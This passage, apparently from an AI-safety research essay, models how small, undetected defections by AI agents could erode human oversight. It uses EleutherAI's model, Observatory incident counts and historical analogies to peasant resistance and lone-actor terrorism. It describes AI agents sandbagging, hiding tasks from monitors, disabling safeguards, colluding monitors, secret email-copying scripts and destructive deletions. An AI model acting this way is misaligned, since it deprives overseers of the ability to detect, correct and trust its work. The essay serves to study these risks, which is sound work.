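where *N* is the number of agents, *r* the defections per agent per month, *m* the share that nobody finds and $R_t$ the repairs made that month. With 10,000 agents, one small defection a month each, 10% never found and no repairs, the stock grows by 1,000 a month and reaches 12,000 after a year. This treats the defections that people do find as repaired at once. If each repair took three days, another 900 or so would be outstanding at any time.

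An agent that did 100 tasks a month and defected in 1% of them would commit one defection a month. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, put the observed rate of misbehaviour at 1% to 5%, based on published tests and monitoring by AI companies. The rate may be lower in practice, because the 2% to 3% that Google DeepMind measured fell to a fraction of 1% when its simulations became more realistic. But assuming that people miss only 10% of defections is optimistic. In the test set-ups that EleutherAI reviewed, monitors caught about 30% to 90% of agents that hid side tasks. If people missed half of all defections, the stock of undetected ones after a year would be 60,000.

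Some damage also disappears before anyone finds it, when someone rewrites the program or a new model replaces the old one. If a sixth of the stock of hidden defections disappears each month, the stock levels off at 6,000, where losses equal the 1,000 new defections a month. The general level is *NrmT*, where *T* is the average number of months a hidden defection lasts. Halving *T* therefore reduces the long-run damage as much as withdrawing half the agents.

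### When 12,000 is ordinary wear

In a year, 10,000 agents that each do 100 tasks a month complete 12 million tasks, so 12,000 missed defections affect 0.1% of them. Human offices probably make mistakes more often than that. If the defections are wrong entries in unrelated accounts, the owners can tolerate them as they do ordinary errors. The defections matter more when their damage accumulates in the same places or makes later defections harder to find.

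Suppose 1,000 sites each have four safeguards, any one of which would prevent a disaster, and one in twenty missed defections disables a randomly chosen safeguard. After a year, 600 such defections have disabled about 14% of the safeguards, but on average fewer than one site has lost all four. After three years, 36% are disabled and about 17 sites have lost all four. Three times as many defections have left about 46 times as many sites unprotected, possibly without any accident to warn the sites' owners. If a shared flaw made the AIs disable all four safeguards wherever they disabled any, the first year's 600 defections would leave 150 sites with no safeguards.

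Damage to logs and tests can also raise *m*, the share of defections that people miss. Suppose *m* starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point for every 1,000 unrepaired defections, until it reaches 100%. The table shows the resulting stock of unrepaired defections.

| Case | After one year | After two years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs, detection unaffected | 12,000 | 24,000 | grows steadily |
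| A sixth repaired each month, detection unaffected | 5,300 | 5,900 | 6,000 |
| No repairs, detection worsens | 21,000 | 88,000 | grows by 10,000 a month |
| A sixth repaired each month, detection worsens | 8,400 | 12,100 | 15,000 |
| Same, with 20,000 agents | 28,900 | 71,800 | 120,000 |

With 10,000 agents, repairs remove damage faster than worsening detection adds to it. With 20,000, worsening detection increases the stock of damage by 20% a month while repairs remove 17%, so the damage compounds until people find nothing. Adding agents can therefore turn manageable damage into a loss of oversight even if no agent behaves worse than before. This assumes that every agent depends on the same logs and tests. If the extra 10,000 had their own logs and tests, each defection would damage a smaller share of them, and the stock would level off.

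### Slow loss of control without resistance

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways that AI could cause an existential catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). On the decisive hypothesis, the cause is one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a shock that it would once have survived causes a collapse. Her examples include manipulation, security threats, mass surveillance, economic upheaval and the loss of rights. The same process happens on a small scale at the sites with four safeguards, where the final shock gets the attention although most of the damage came earlier. Apollo Research is similarly concerned that society could drift into a "state of vulnerability" to loss of control.

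Kasirzadeh's hypothesis does not require any AI to resist people. The harms that accumulate can come from a government using an obedient AI to spy on its citizens as well as from an AI disabling a safeguard. Evidence that AI is causing many small harms could therefore support the hypothesis without supporting the claim that AIs are resisting.

In a related argument, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that the economy, culture and states serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to keep them reasonably content, and that reason weakens if AI does the work and AI companies pay most of the taxes. Losses of human influence in one area can then speed up losses in another, for example when companies that no longer need workers spend their profits on lobbying.

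This can happen even if every AI does what its operator wants, so Kulveit and colleagues stress that aligning AIs with their designers' intentions is not enough. Chin and colleagues summarise the remedies Kulveit's team proposes as measuring how much influence people have lost, preventing AI from gaining too much influence, and strengthening human influence. Resistance by AIs would add to the problem, mostly by spoiling the records people would need to measure their lost influence.

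### EleutherAI's model of oversight

David Johnston's 2026 model for EleutherAI does include AIs that work against oversight. It covers the AI labour that goes into building the next generation of AI, and divides it into cooperative and uncooperative work. Uncooperative work misbehaves and tends to pass the misbehaviour on to later systems. Its share of all AI labour, $q_u$, changes according to

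$$q_u' = \gamma\left(\frac{F_u}{F} - q_u\right)$$

where *F* is all new AI labour and $F_u$ is the uncooperative part of it. The share moves towards whatever fraction of new labour is uncooperative, at a speed γ that depends on how quickly new systems replace old ones. The prime marks the change each time AI labour grows about 2.7-fold, not the change per month, so faster AI progress gives the same path in less time.

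The uncooperative part of new labour is

$$F_u = (1 - O_{\text{fix}})(k_{cu}q_c + k_{hu}q_h + k_{uu}q_u)$$

The first two terms in the second bracket are leakage, meaning uncooperative behaviour that cooperative AIs (share $q_c$) and human developers (labour $q_h$ relative to AI labour) produce by accident. The last term is uncooperative labour reproducing itself. $O_{\text{fix}}$ is the fraction of misbehaviour that people and cooperative AIs have found and fixed. It corresponds to the "share found" term in the stock-and-flow formula, except that here the AIs can lower it.

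They do this by adding to a stock of evasion, *e*, which makes misbehaviour harder to find:

$$e' = c_0 + \frac{a\,c_m q_u}{F} - e$$

The constant $c_0$ represents AI work becoming harder to monitor as automation makes it larger, faster and stranger, even if no AI is hiding anything. The next term represents deliberate evasion by uncooperative AIs. $c_m$ is how fast cooperative labour produces monitoring, and *a* is how much better uncooperative labour is at producing evasion.

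At Johnston's central estimates, leakage is 6.2% for both humans and AIs, uncooperative labour reproduces as well as cooperative labour ($k_{uu}=1$), and *a* is 2. The uncooperative share rises from 5% and settles at about 25%. By then, human labour is negligible, and the equations imply that monitoring covers only about a third of misbehaviour and people have fixed about a fifth. Leakage and reproduction supply uncooperative labour equal to about 30% of the existing total. The fixes cut this to 24%, which is about 25% of the new labour that remains after them. About two-thirds of the evasion stock at that point comes from $c_0$, so most of the difficulty of oversight in this model comes from growth rather than resistance.

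Johnston treats a share above 10% as high risk. On the central path, the share passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour matches human labour, if growth continues at the assumed pace. When he varied the uncertain estimates, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of simulations. Tripling monitoring effort or fixing known problems six times faster would keep the central path under 10%. But faster fixing alone could not get the share much below 8%, because developers can only fix problems they have observed.

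The 25% is not a forecast, because the model counts all of today's misbehaviour as self-propagating. Johnston says this is untrue but expects it to become more accurate. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5%. Several of the other estimates rest on weak proxies or general arguments. The most secure conclusion seems to be that the outcome depends on self-propagation. Without it, the central estimate of leakage would never push the share much above 5%.

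The AIs in the model do not have to cooperate with each other. Johnston is unsure whether uncooperative labour would form a coherent "team", and he leaves out any organised fight against cooperative AIs. But some of what he counts as reproduction, such as the mislabelled transcripts, may be deliberate help for later models, which would go beyond uncoordinated resistance.

### Getting used to faults

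People can stop responding to faults they can see. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster. In 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, engineers found that hot gas had damaged a rubber ring sealing a joint in one of the booster rockets. The design allowed for no such damage. The engineers studied the ring, judged that it still had a safety margin, and kept flying. Later flights came back with more damage, and they raised the amount they considered acceptable. On a cold morning in January 1986 a joint failed, and all seven people aboard Challenger died.

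Vaughan found that people mostly followed their procedures, and that their past decisions made the next one look reasonable. The process is hard to stop by punishing anyone, because she did not find a group of managers knowingly breaking the rules to keep to a schedule.

Suppose reviewers of AI work object only when the monthly fault rate is at least 10% higher than in the previous month. A rate that starts at 1% of tasks and grows by 9% a month would never trigger an objection, but it would reach 2.8% after one year and 7.9% after two. Comparing each month with a fixed standard would catch the increase, provided nobody revised the standard.

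The alert that OpenAI misjudged before the Hugging Face attack may be an example, since the company already knew about the agents' message board. That familiarity could explain why it let the evaluation continue, but the decision could also have been an ordinary mistake by people who didn't have all the relevant information.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

The best-known count of small defections comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, a project backed by the UK government and run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X for posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or alarm, and included a screenshot or a shared chat. They found 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the other 183,420 on a scale up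 to 9. A post needed a score of at least 5, which meant that misalignment or concealment was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

Most of these were marginal, with 516 scoring 5 and none scoring 9. The only 8 went to the agent that published an attack on a matplotlib maintainer. The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts, where Claude agreed with the human consensus slightly more closely than two human experts agreed with each other. However, some of the AIs Claude was judging were Claude models, and Claude models have mislabelled other models' conduct in at least one experiment.

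The monthly total rose from 65 incidents at the start to 319 at the end. Hindustan Times reports that the Observatory later recorded 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, above its previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in the year so far.

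These figures are counts, not rates per agent or per task. If agents did twice as much work in July as in June, the same behaviour would produce twice as many incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared their 4.9-fold increase with other trends on X. Posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold and posts that were negative about AI rose 1.3-fold, so a general increase in complaints cannot explain the result. But neither trend measures how much people used AI agents. The researchers accept that the increase could reflect wider use, a greater propensity to misbehave, or better reporting.

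The totals depend heavily on what users report. A user has to notice the incident, recognise it as important and post about it on X, and most of those who did so in 2026 were software developers. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news stories, added 148 incidents from May to July. That is about half the number the Observatory found in July alone.

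A falling count might mean that agents have become better at hiding their defections. In the 10,000-agent example, people find 9,000 defections a month when they miss 10%. If they missed 55%, they would find only 4,500, so reports would probably halve while the hidden damage grew five and a half times as fast. The Observatory may already be missing concealed behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear cases of AIs giving false accounts of their own reasoning, and suggest that such cases may be too subtle to notice outside a laboratory.

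The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a warning scale that depends less on totals. The scale rises from level 1 to level 2 when signs previously seen only in research appear in isolated incidents in real use, or when several research findings point to the same problem. The Observatory's cases would put the world at level 2 or higher, regardless of how many posts it had missed.

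### Are minor faults easy to fix?

Small faults may, however, be the ones people handle best. They happen often, so developers notice and learn from them, and one repair can correct every copy of a model. The evidence partly supports this. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that most of the harm in their cases was limited or easy to reverse, because programmers keep backups and old versions of their work. EleutherAI estimated from Anthropic's published audits that known kinds of misbehaviour halve about every four months as new models come out. Some faults come to light before they do any harm. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them, according to Hindustan Times.

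The objection is strongest when the people who repair the damage can rely on something the AI could not change or delete. In one of the Observatory's cases, Claude Code deleted an entire live system, including two and a half years of students' submitted work. The owner was almost certain to notice. But if an agent had quietly altered a few of the submissions, and the backups had copied the altered versions, nothing would have prompted a repair.

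The four-month figure has the same weakness, because it covers misbehaviour that the audits already look for. When Anthropic retested the same models with newer audits, their misbehaviour scores tended to rise, as EleutherAI's model predicted. The more likely explanation is that the older audits missed some misbehaviour, though the newer ones may instead provoke more of it. Verma (2026) argues more generally in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do.

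Fixes can also cause new problems. OpenAI thought the email scripts might have come from training meant to help its models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read.

The disagreement is largely about the size of *m*, which people can estimate. Johnston recommends saving old models and samples of their work so that auditors can retest them with better methods. Once new methods stop finding anything new in an old model, auditors can estimate how much they missed while it was in use. This takes time, and the estimate applies to a model that developers may have retired.

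Auditors can estimate the miss rate more quickly by planting faults. If they insert 200 false entries into a set of logs and reviewers find 140, the reviewers are probably missing about 30% of similar real entries. At that rate, 10,000 agents that each defect once a month would leave 36,000 defections unrepaired after a year, three times the original figure. Even this may be too low, because an AI could be better at hiding its defections than the auditors are at hiding false entries.

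## What everyday resistance by subordinate groups shows

Peasants, slaves and conscripts have worn down stronger opponents through small, separate acts, and historians know how some of those contests ended. The best-known account is *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), in which the American political scientist James C. Scott asked what people do when open revolt would probably get them killed. He used the term "everyday resistance" for acts such as foot-dragging, false compliance, pilfering, feigned ignorance, desertion, arson and sabotage. Such acts take little or no planning, usually benefit the person who does them, and avoid a direct challenge to authority. Scott guessed that over the long run they often achieved more than rebellions, most of which were defeated.

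### Work and wages in a Malaysian village

Scott lived for fourteen months between 1978 and 1980 in a rice-growing village of about seventy households in the state of Kedah. He called the village Sedaka to protect the people there. Farmers had begun growing two crops a year in 1972, which mostly helped the richer ones. Combine harvesters arrived in 1976 and eliminated about two-thirds of the paid work open to smallholders and landless labourers.

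The women who planted rice seedlings for wages tried to stop farmers from using combine harvesters by boycotting them. In 1977, three of Sedaka's five planting gangs sent word through intermediaries that they would be reluctant to plant for anyone who had hired a combine the season before. When planting began, they told those farmers they were busy rather than refusing outright, so they could always deny that there was a boycott. After more than two weeks, six farmers with about 70 acres between them let it be known that they were hiring workers from outside, and the gangs gave in. At least once, women from Sedaka had themselves unknowingly planted for a farmer elsewhere whose local workers had turned him down for using a combine.

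In other villages, people threw the combines' batteries into irrigation ditches, put sand in their fuel tanks and set one combine on fire. Neighbours told the police nothing. The police arrested two men over the fire but released them for lack of evidence. Scott thought the sabotage and boycotts delayed the combines somewhat but could not stop them.

Resistance over ordinary work was less dramatic. Farmers paid threshers about two Malaysian dollars for each sack of rice they beat from the cut stalks. The first two or three strokes dislodge 80% to 90% of the grain, but getting most of the rest can take six or seven. A thresher who stopped after the first few strokes might earn 20 dollars a day, compared with 10 to 12 for thorough work, and the women in his family could later gather the grain he had left. Farmers walked around the field to supervise, but whenever a farmer was at the far corner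 or preparing a snack, the threshers beat each sheaf fewer times.

### A tithe that mostly disappeared

The same region's peasants had much more success against a religious tax. In 1960, the provincial authorities took over the Islamic tithe, a tenth of the rice harvest that people had previously given locally and voluntarily. Scott's 1989 essay *Everyday Forms Of Resistance* describes how villagers avoided it. Some never registered their land. Others understated the size of their fields or harvest, delivered less than they had declared, or handed over spoiled rice mixed with straw and stones.

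In a local sample that Scott considered probably representative, farmers delivered on average less than a fifth of the tax they owed, or under 2% of their harvest instead of 10%. Nobody rioted, petitioned or demonstrated, and the tax remained law, so only someone who compared the harvests with the receipts would have noticed that it had failed.

Greed does not fully explain this, since most villagers still gave tithe gifts to poor relatives, neighbours and religious teachers. They objected that rice growers had to pay while businessmen and officials did not, and that none of the grain came back to the village's poor.

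Each act of evasion took little effort and was easy to pass off as a mistake or a bad harvest, and the authorities had no organisation to ban and no leader to arrest. Evaders were also safer when there were more of them. Suppose officials can prosecute 100 households a year, evasion saves a household 1 unit, and a conviction costs it 20. If 500 households evade, each has a 20% chance of conviction, so the expected cost of evading is 4 units. If 5,000 evade, the chance falls to 2% and the expected cost to 0.4. Officials would then have to prosecute more than 250 households a year to make evasion cost more than it saves, whereas 100 was more than enough when only 500 evaded.

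Scott makes this point without the arithmetic. He argues that once evasion becomes customary, the rule is harder for any later government to enforce. He expected that if gamekeepers punished poachers less often for a few months, more people would take rabbits, until doing so seemed like a right.

The Malaysian government could have hired more inspectors and prosecuted thousands of cases. It held back because the ruling party needed rural votes, so the peasants' success depended on their political influence as well as their methods.

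### Deserters and missing farmland

Everyday resistance can also weaken a whole state. According to the historian Armstead Robinson, whose work Scott relies on, as many as 250,000 people deserted the Confederate army or avoided conscription during the American Civil War. That is five times the number of white men from the Confederate states who fought for the Union. Many of the deserters were poor hill farmers who had little stake in slavery, resented draft exemptions for planters' sons, and wanted to go home to their hungry families. Slaves also worked slowly or fled, which deprived the army of food and money.

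Scott concludes that the refusal to fight was decisive in the Confederate defeats at Antietam and in eastern Tennessee. This may be too strong, because the Confederacy also faced an enemy with far more men and industry. The figure of 250,000 also includes men who never joined the army, so it overstates how many left. Still, an army that loses soldiers on a scale close to this is in serious trouble, even if none of them intends to bring it down.

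In the early 1950s, Hungary's communist government demanded fixed deliveries of crops. Whenever land changed hands, peasants recorded slightly less of it than before, and by 1954 an estimated 1.3 million acres had vanished from the records. Local officials helped, because a smaller official acreage made their delivery targets easier to meet. The government relaxed its policy after 1954, which Scott attributes mainly to this resistance. He makes a similar claim about China's 1978 reforms, many of which legalised what peasants and local officials were already doing.

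The Hungarian authorities punished the peasants harshly, and had imprisoned or interned more than a fifth of the village population by 1953. Soviet peasants suffered much more. When they hid, sold or destroyed their grain in 1929 and 1930, Stalin forced them onto collective farms. Scott cites a conservative estimate that the deportations, executions and famine that followed killed ten million people. Production collapsed, but the state controlled more of what remained.

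A government willing to accept any losses can therefore defeat everyday resistance, at least for a time. Otherwise the result seems to depend on whether the stronger side can do without the people who resist. The farmers in Sedaka found other planters within weeks, so the boycott collapsed. The Confederacy could not easily replace its soldiers, and the Malaysian ruling party could not easily replace its rural voters.

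### Does it change who holds power?

Many historians have thought such acts change little. As Scott recounts, Eugene Genovese held that only insurrection directly challenged American slavery. In his view, stealing and shirking implied that slaves accepted the existing order and were objecting to breaches of its rules. Gerald Mullin called the field slaves' pilfering and laziness a limited and perhaps self-indulgent kind of rebelliousness.

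Scott replied that self-interested acts can have revolutionary results. In the summer of 1917, Russian soldiers deserted in huge numbers to save their lives and get a share of the land peasants were seizing at home. Their departure destroyed the army that had put down the revolution of 1905. He added that historians who count only open defiance as resistance may be measuring repression, because people who would be shot for protesting will steal or run away instead.

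Cochrane, in *Revisiting Scott's (1985) Weapons of the Weak*, quotes Scott's warning against romanticising these methods, since they were unlikely to affect exploitation more than marginally. Everyday resisters also help to maintain the appearance of obedience, as when a poacher confirms a landlord's authority by bowing to him in public while stealing from him. Johansson and Vinthagen (2014), in *Dimensions of Everyday Resistance*, argue that resistance can even strengthen the domination it opposes, partly because it may provoke new opposing forces and alliances.

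The critics and Scott are partly talking about different outcomes. Everyday resistance can ruin an institution, such as a tax or an army, without giving the resisters any say in what replaces it. Russia's deserters made the revolution possible, but the Bolsheviks, who had an organisation, took power. Separate AIs that weakened human control could similarly allow somebody else to take over, such as one capable AI or a group of people.

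The comparison gives much less support to the claim that the loss would be permanent. In each of these cases, some human government soon had working armies and tax collectors again. Scott's examples show that many small acts can disable an institution, but anyone who argues that disempowerment would last also has to explain why people could not rebuild the institution. Christiano's answer was that the AIs would still be there afterwards and would be hard to remove.

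The historical evidence also suffers from selection bias. Quiet resisters try to stay out of the records, so historians know mostly about the cases where something large eventually failed, and many other cases may have made no difference. Because the evidence is hidden, historians can also easily blame resistance for shortfalls that drought or incompetence could explain.

### Does resistance need intent?

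Hollander and Einwohner (2004), in *Conceptualizing Resistance*, found that nearly all researchers use "resistance" to mean some act of opposition, but that they disagree on whether other people must recognise the act as resistance and whether the person must intend it as such. Hollander and Einwohner sorted kinds of resistance by whether the act is intended and recognised as resistance.

Scott's definition of resistance requires intent but not success, so a failed boycott still counts. He admitted that intent is hard to establish. An English poacher may have been rejecting the gentry's claim to own wild animals, but he also wanted rabbit stew, and he might not have been able to say which mattered more. Thieves also rarely explain their motives. Johansson and Vinthagen avoid the problem by treating everyday resistance as a practice, regardless of intent or outcome. They object that Hollander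 and Einwohner's categories give too much weight to what people are conscious of doing.

A skipped check does the same harm whether the AI was careless or trying to weaken oversight. Intent still matters because it affects how the AI responds to supervision. A careless thresher leaves grain on the stalks whether or not the farmer is watching, but a calculating one works properly until the farmer turns away. Inspecting a random tenth of the sheaves afterwards will give the farmer a fair estimate of his losses from both, but if he judges only by the work he watches, he will catch the careless thresher and conclude that the calculating one is honest.

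### Deliberate underperformance by AI models

The closest AI counterpart to foot-dragging is deliberate underperformance, which AI researchers often call sandbagging. In experiments, some models have deliberately performed below their ability when given a reason to, such as a warning that developers would restrict them if they scored high. Researchers design these experiments to tempt the models, so the results show that models can sandbag but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

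An AI that refused a task would attract attention, but one that did it slightly badly might not, because today's models often fail at things they seem able to do. This gives AIs a better excuse than most of Scott's peasants had. A farmer who knows how much rice a field normally yields can tell when a lot is missing, but people often don't know how well an AI should do a task, particularly when they cannot do it themselves.

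Underperformance would also do more damage on some tasks than in a rice field. If a thresher leaves 15% of the grain behind, the farmer loses 15% of the harvest. If an AI reports only 85 of 100 security holes, an attacker may need just one of the other 15. Mild foot-dragging by AIs that test and monitor other systems could therefore do much more harm than the same foot-dragging in bookkeeping.

The thresher is in some ways a better model for AI than the tithe evader, because he doesn't need a grievance to act as he does. He is paid by the sack, so stopping after three strokes is profitable even if he thinks the farmer is fair. Training can create a similar incentive if it rewards an AI for work that looks finished. Many AIs could then leave the same work unfinished without resenting anyone, and better-designed rewards might prevent much of this.

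Tithe evasion is the better comparison if AIs come to object to human control itself. Removing one opportunity to resist might then only lead them to look for another, just as villagers who could not hide their land could still deliver wet rice.

### Neighbours who keep quiet

Scott's peasants had no organisation, but he argued that most everyday resistance needs a good deal of tacit cooperation. A poacher depends on neighbours who will not testify against him, and a slave who steals food depends on other slaves' silence. Hungarian peasants knew that others were resisting too, and that this made each of them safer. Folk tales about bandits and tricksters helped by making evasion seem admirable.

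In Carlsmith's terms, a poacher who counts on his neighbours' silence is coordinating with them. Scott's cases are therefore good evidence that widespread resistance can happen without leaders, meetings and plans, but weaker evidence that it can happen without mutual help. Desertion may come closest to uncoordinated resistance, since a soldier can decide alone to walk home. But Scott thought the authorities could have stopped desertion if communities had not supported the deserters.

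AIs don't share a village culture, but shared training might partly substitute for one. Copies of one model would tend to find the same acts acceptable without discussing them. A monitor from the same model family might therefore let a defection pass, much as a neighbour would.

This substitute could be much weaker than a real culture of silence. A villager who informed on a neighbour still had to live beside him, and could expect gossip, snubs or worse. An AI that reports another AI faces no such penalty unless someone has created one. Developers can also train monitors to report other AIs, and can use models from other companies as monitors, while a landlord had little hope of replacing the whole village with people who owed its members nothing.

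Peasants also knew roughly how many others were evading the tithe, which gave each of them confidence. AIs that defect separately make one another safer in the same way, by keeping investigators busy, but an AI that doesn't know about the others can't take this into account. The self-reinforcing growth that Scott describes would then be weaker, unless the AIs learned of one another's defections.

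### Inspection and replacement

Scott learned what the poor in Sedaka thought of the rich by living among them and talking to them alone. In public they were polite. One labourer, Hamzah, said nothing when a rich farmer underpaid him, because he might need work from the same man later, but he told Scott he was angry in his heart. Scott developed this contrast in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). According to American Anthropologist's *From the Archives*, the book compares the "public" transcripts of subordinate groups, which are what they say in front of the powerful, with their "hidden" transcripts, which are what they say when it is safe. In *Weapons of the Weak* he had already proposed that the greater the difference in power, the more the weaker side conceals.

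Developers have tools that no landlord had. They can record what an AI does and read much of the reasoning it writes down. They can also run the same model on the same task a thousand times, changing one detail each time, whereas a landlord could not rerun a harvest to see whether his threshers worked harder when he was watching. Anthropic used this method when it replayed the session in which Mythos 5 attacked a public software project.

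These tools are limited because nobody can read every record and a model may act for reasons it never writes down. Scott's proposal also suggests that if developers punish a model for stating an unwelcome reason, the model might learn to leave out the reason and keep the behaviour, much as Hamzah learned to keep quiet. The analogy cannot establish this, because Hamzah understood his situation and chose to protect himself, whereas training might change a model's behaviour without any such choice.

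The largest difference between peasants and AIs is probably that AIs are easier to replace. A developer can recall thousands of copies of a model at once, whereas no single arrest could have stopped thousands of tithe evaders, because they had no leader. The closest parallel is the boycott in Sedaka, which failed as soon as the farmers had other workers. A developer also doesn't need an AI's vote, and withdrawing a model causes none of the human suffering that might deter a decent government from treating peasants as Stalin did.

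People who depend on an AI and have no sound substitute are closer to the Confederate generals, who had to keep fighting with the soldiers who had not left. AIs might even have some political weight, because the businesses and customers that depend on them would object to losing them.

Human supervisors may also have reasons to overlook the problem. Hungarian officials accepted false land records because doing so helped them meet their own targets. A manager whose bonus depends on how much work the company's AIs complete has a similar reason not to look closely at work that only appears finished. The manager doesn't need to sympathize with the AIs or have any agreement with them. Better inspection tools would not help if nobody wanted to use them.

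## What leaderless resistance and lone attackers show

Leaderless resistance is a strategy for people who want to defeat a government or an industry, unlike the villagers who dodged the tithe to keep their rice. Individuals and tiny groups, called cells, attack the same enemy for the same cause, but they have no common commander and don't share their plans with each other. Researchers usually call the most violent form lone-actor or lone-wolf terrorism, and their counts give a rough idea of how much separate attackers can achieve against a strong opponent.

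### From Amoss to Beam

*Leaderless Resistance* (Beam, 1992) credits the idea of leaderless resistance to Ulius Louis Amoss, who ran the International Service of Information in Baltimore and first wrote about the idea on 17 April 1962. Amoss feared a Communist takeover of the United States. Louis Beam, a white supremacist and Ku Klux Klan member, turned the idea against the US government in his essay, which he wrote in 1983 and reissued in 1992.

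Others had reached similar conclusions earlier. Spaaij (2010) notes in *The Enigma of Lone Wolf Terrorism* that some nineteenth-century anarchists preferred to act alone or in small groups because they thought any large organisation would end up coercing people. In the early 1970s, the American neo-Nazi Joseph Tommasi urged his followers to act alone.

Beam's main concern was infiltration. *Leaderless resistance today* (Garfinkel, 2003) quotes passages in which he argues that surveillance can expose a conventional organisation's chain of command, and that government informers had repeatedly destroyed groups like his from within. If cells don't know each other, an informer in one cell can't betray the rest.

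Suppose each member of a plot has a 30% chance of exposing it, by talking, getting caught or turning informant. A lone attacker goes undetected 70% of the time, but a group of ten only about 3% of the time. If the same ten people acted separately, seven would go undetected on average, and the other three could not name them.

But leaderless cells have to manage without the money, training and equipment that organisations supply to their members. Nobody can plan a campaign, build wide political support, negotiate, or call off the violence once the movement has what it wants. Garfinkel calls leaderless resistance a desperate strategy for movements that lack popular support and fear infiltrators.

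Lone attackers also have less choice of targets. *Key Issues and Research Agendas in Lone Wolf Terrorism* (Spaaij and Hamm, 2015) cites Michael Becker's description of them as "weak opportunists". Ideology mostly determines whom they want to attack, but their weakness leads many to strike in places they already know.

### How many attacks, and how deadly

Lone attacks are rare. Spaaij searched a database of terrorist incidents in 15 countries from 1968 to May 2007 and found 72 lone cases, or 1.28% of 5,646 incidents. This probably understates their share, because he counted all of one person's attacks, such as Theodore Kaczynski's bombings in the United States from 1978 to 1996, as a single case.

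Spaaij's later book counts attacks instead. *Understanding Lone Wolf Terrorism*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, gives 198 incidents by 88 people in 15 Western countries between 1968 and 2010, out of a total of 11,235, which is still under 1.8%. The 88 attackers killed 123 people, or 0.62 per incident, while terrorist attacks of all kinds in those countries killed 1.6 on average, according to War on the Rocks, a website about military affairs.

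Lone attackers have since become the main source of deadly terrorism in the West. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) attributes 93% of fatal attacks there over the previous five years to them. This is consistent with Spaaij's findings, because he counted all incidents, including non-fatal ones, in decades when organised groups were much more active in Western countries. The totals remain small. Terrorism killed 57 people in the West in 2025, a sharp rise on the year before, and 5,582 worldwide, with four organisations causing about 70% of the worldwide deaths.

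The most detailed European figures come from a project led by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence research body. Palombi and Gomis (2016), in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, report that lone attackers carried out 72 attacks in 30 countries between 2000 and 2014 and killed 195 people. There were 98 plots in total, including those that never became attacks, and 76% of them caused no deaths, according to IBTimes UK's *Far-right lone wolves 'pose greater threat' than Islamists acting alone*. Anders Breivik killed 77 of the 195 people in Norway on a single day in 2011. Deaths averaged 1.99 per plot, or 1.22 if his attack is excluded.

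Even excluding Breivik, the European attackers killed about 1.7 people per attack, close to the average that Spaaij found for terrorism in general. The common claim that lone attackers are less deadly therefore depends on the data used. Part of the difference may come from how the studies counted failed attempts.

Palombi and Gomis describe many lone attackers as grossly incompetent, including a man who set off a bomb on a busy Stockholm street and killed only himself. The 19% of attackers with some military training caused 29% of the deaths, which suggests that skill helps, though trained attackers may have had other advantages too. Deaths also depended heavily on what weapons the attackers could get, so Palombi and Gomis recommended tighter controls on weapons and saw no need to give the security services stronger powers.

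### How many get through

The European Union's count of attacks includes those that the authorities foiled. Its members reported 58 attacks in 2024, of which 34 were completed, five failed and 19 were foiled, according to eucrim's *Europol TE-SAT 2025*. They reported 45 in 2025, of which 22 were completed, three failed and 20 were foiled, according to the breakdown in World Border Security Congress' *When violence shapes identities in a larger pool of perpetrators*. Most of the attacks and plots in 2025 involved lone actors or small, self-initiated cells using fairly simple methods, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026*.

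Acting alone seems to help people avoid the police. The Institute for Economics & Peace found that lone attackers in the West were three times as likely to carry out an attack as groups of two or more. If a group's attack is 2.6 times as deadly, as Spaaij's figures suggest, but only a third as likely to happen, the two kinds of plot cause about the same number of deaths on average. Lone attackers may therefore lose in deadliness what they gain in secrecy, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different periods.

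The same index reports that the authorities foiled 68% of plots by adults between 2022 and 2025, and 97% of plots involving a minor. These rates are hard to interpret because they leave out people who gave up before anyone noticed, and they may include plots that would not have progressed without an undercover agent's encouragement.

### Who knew beforehand

Most lone attackers tell somebody. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 people who had carried out or planned lone attacks in the United States and Europe. Other people knew about the person's extremist views in 79% of the cases, family or friends knew of a specific intent to commit terrorism in 64%, and somebody knew details of the preparations in 58% (summarised in Rose and Morrison, 2021, *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists*).

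Researchers call this leakage, and other studies have found even more of it. One that Rose and Morrison cite found it in 85% of lone attackers, and another found that 86% had told others about their extreme convictions. The RUSI-led project found a different sign, a visible change in behaviour, in 34% of the lone attackers it studied. The share was 50% among religiously inspired attackers and 15% among right-wing ones (RUSI, 2016).

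Rose and Morrison then examined 31 people whom US courts had convicted over attacks or plots inspired by Islamic State. They tended to express support for the group publicly and online, but they more often revealed their intentions and plans in conversation with people they thought were fellow sympathisers, some of whom were undercover FBI agents. Some of the 31 had one or two accomplices, so not all of these disclosures were lapses by people working alone.

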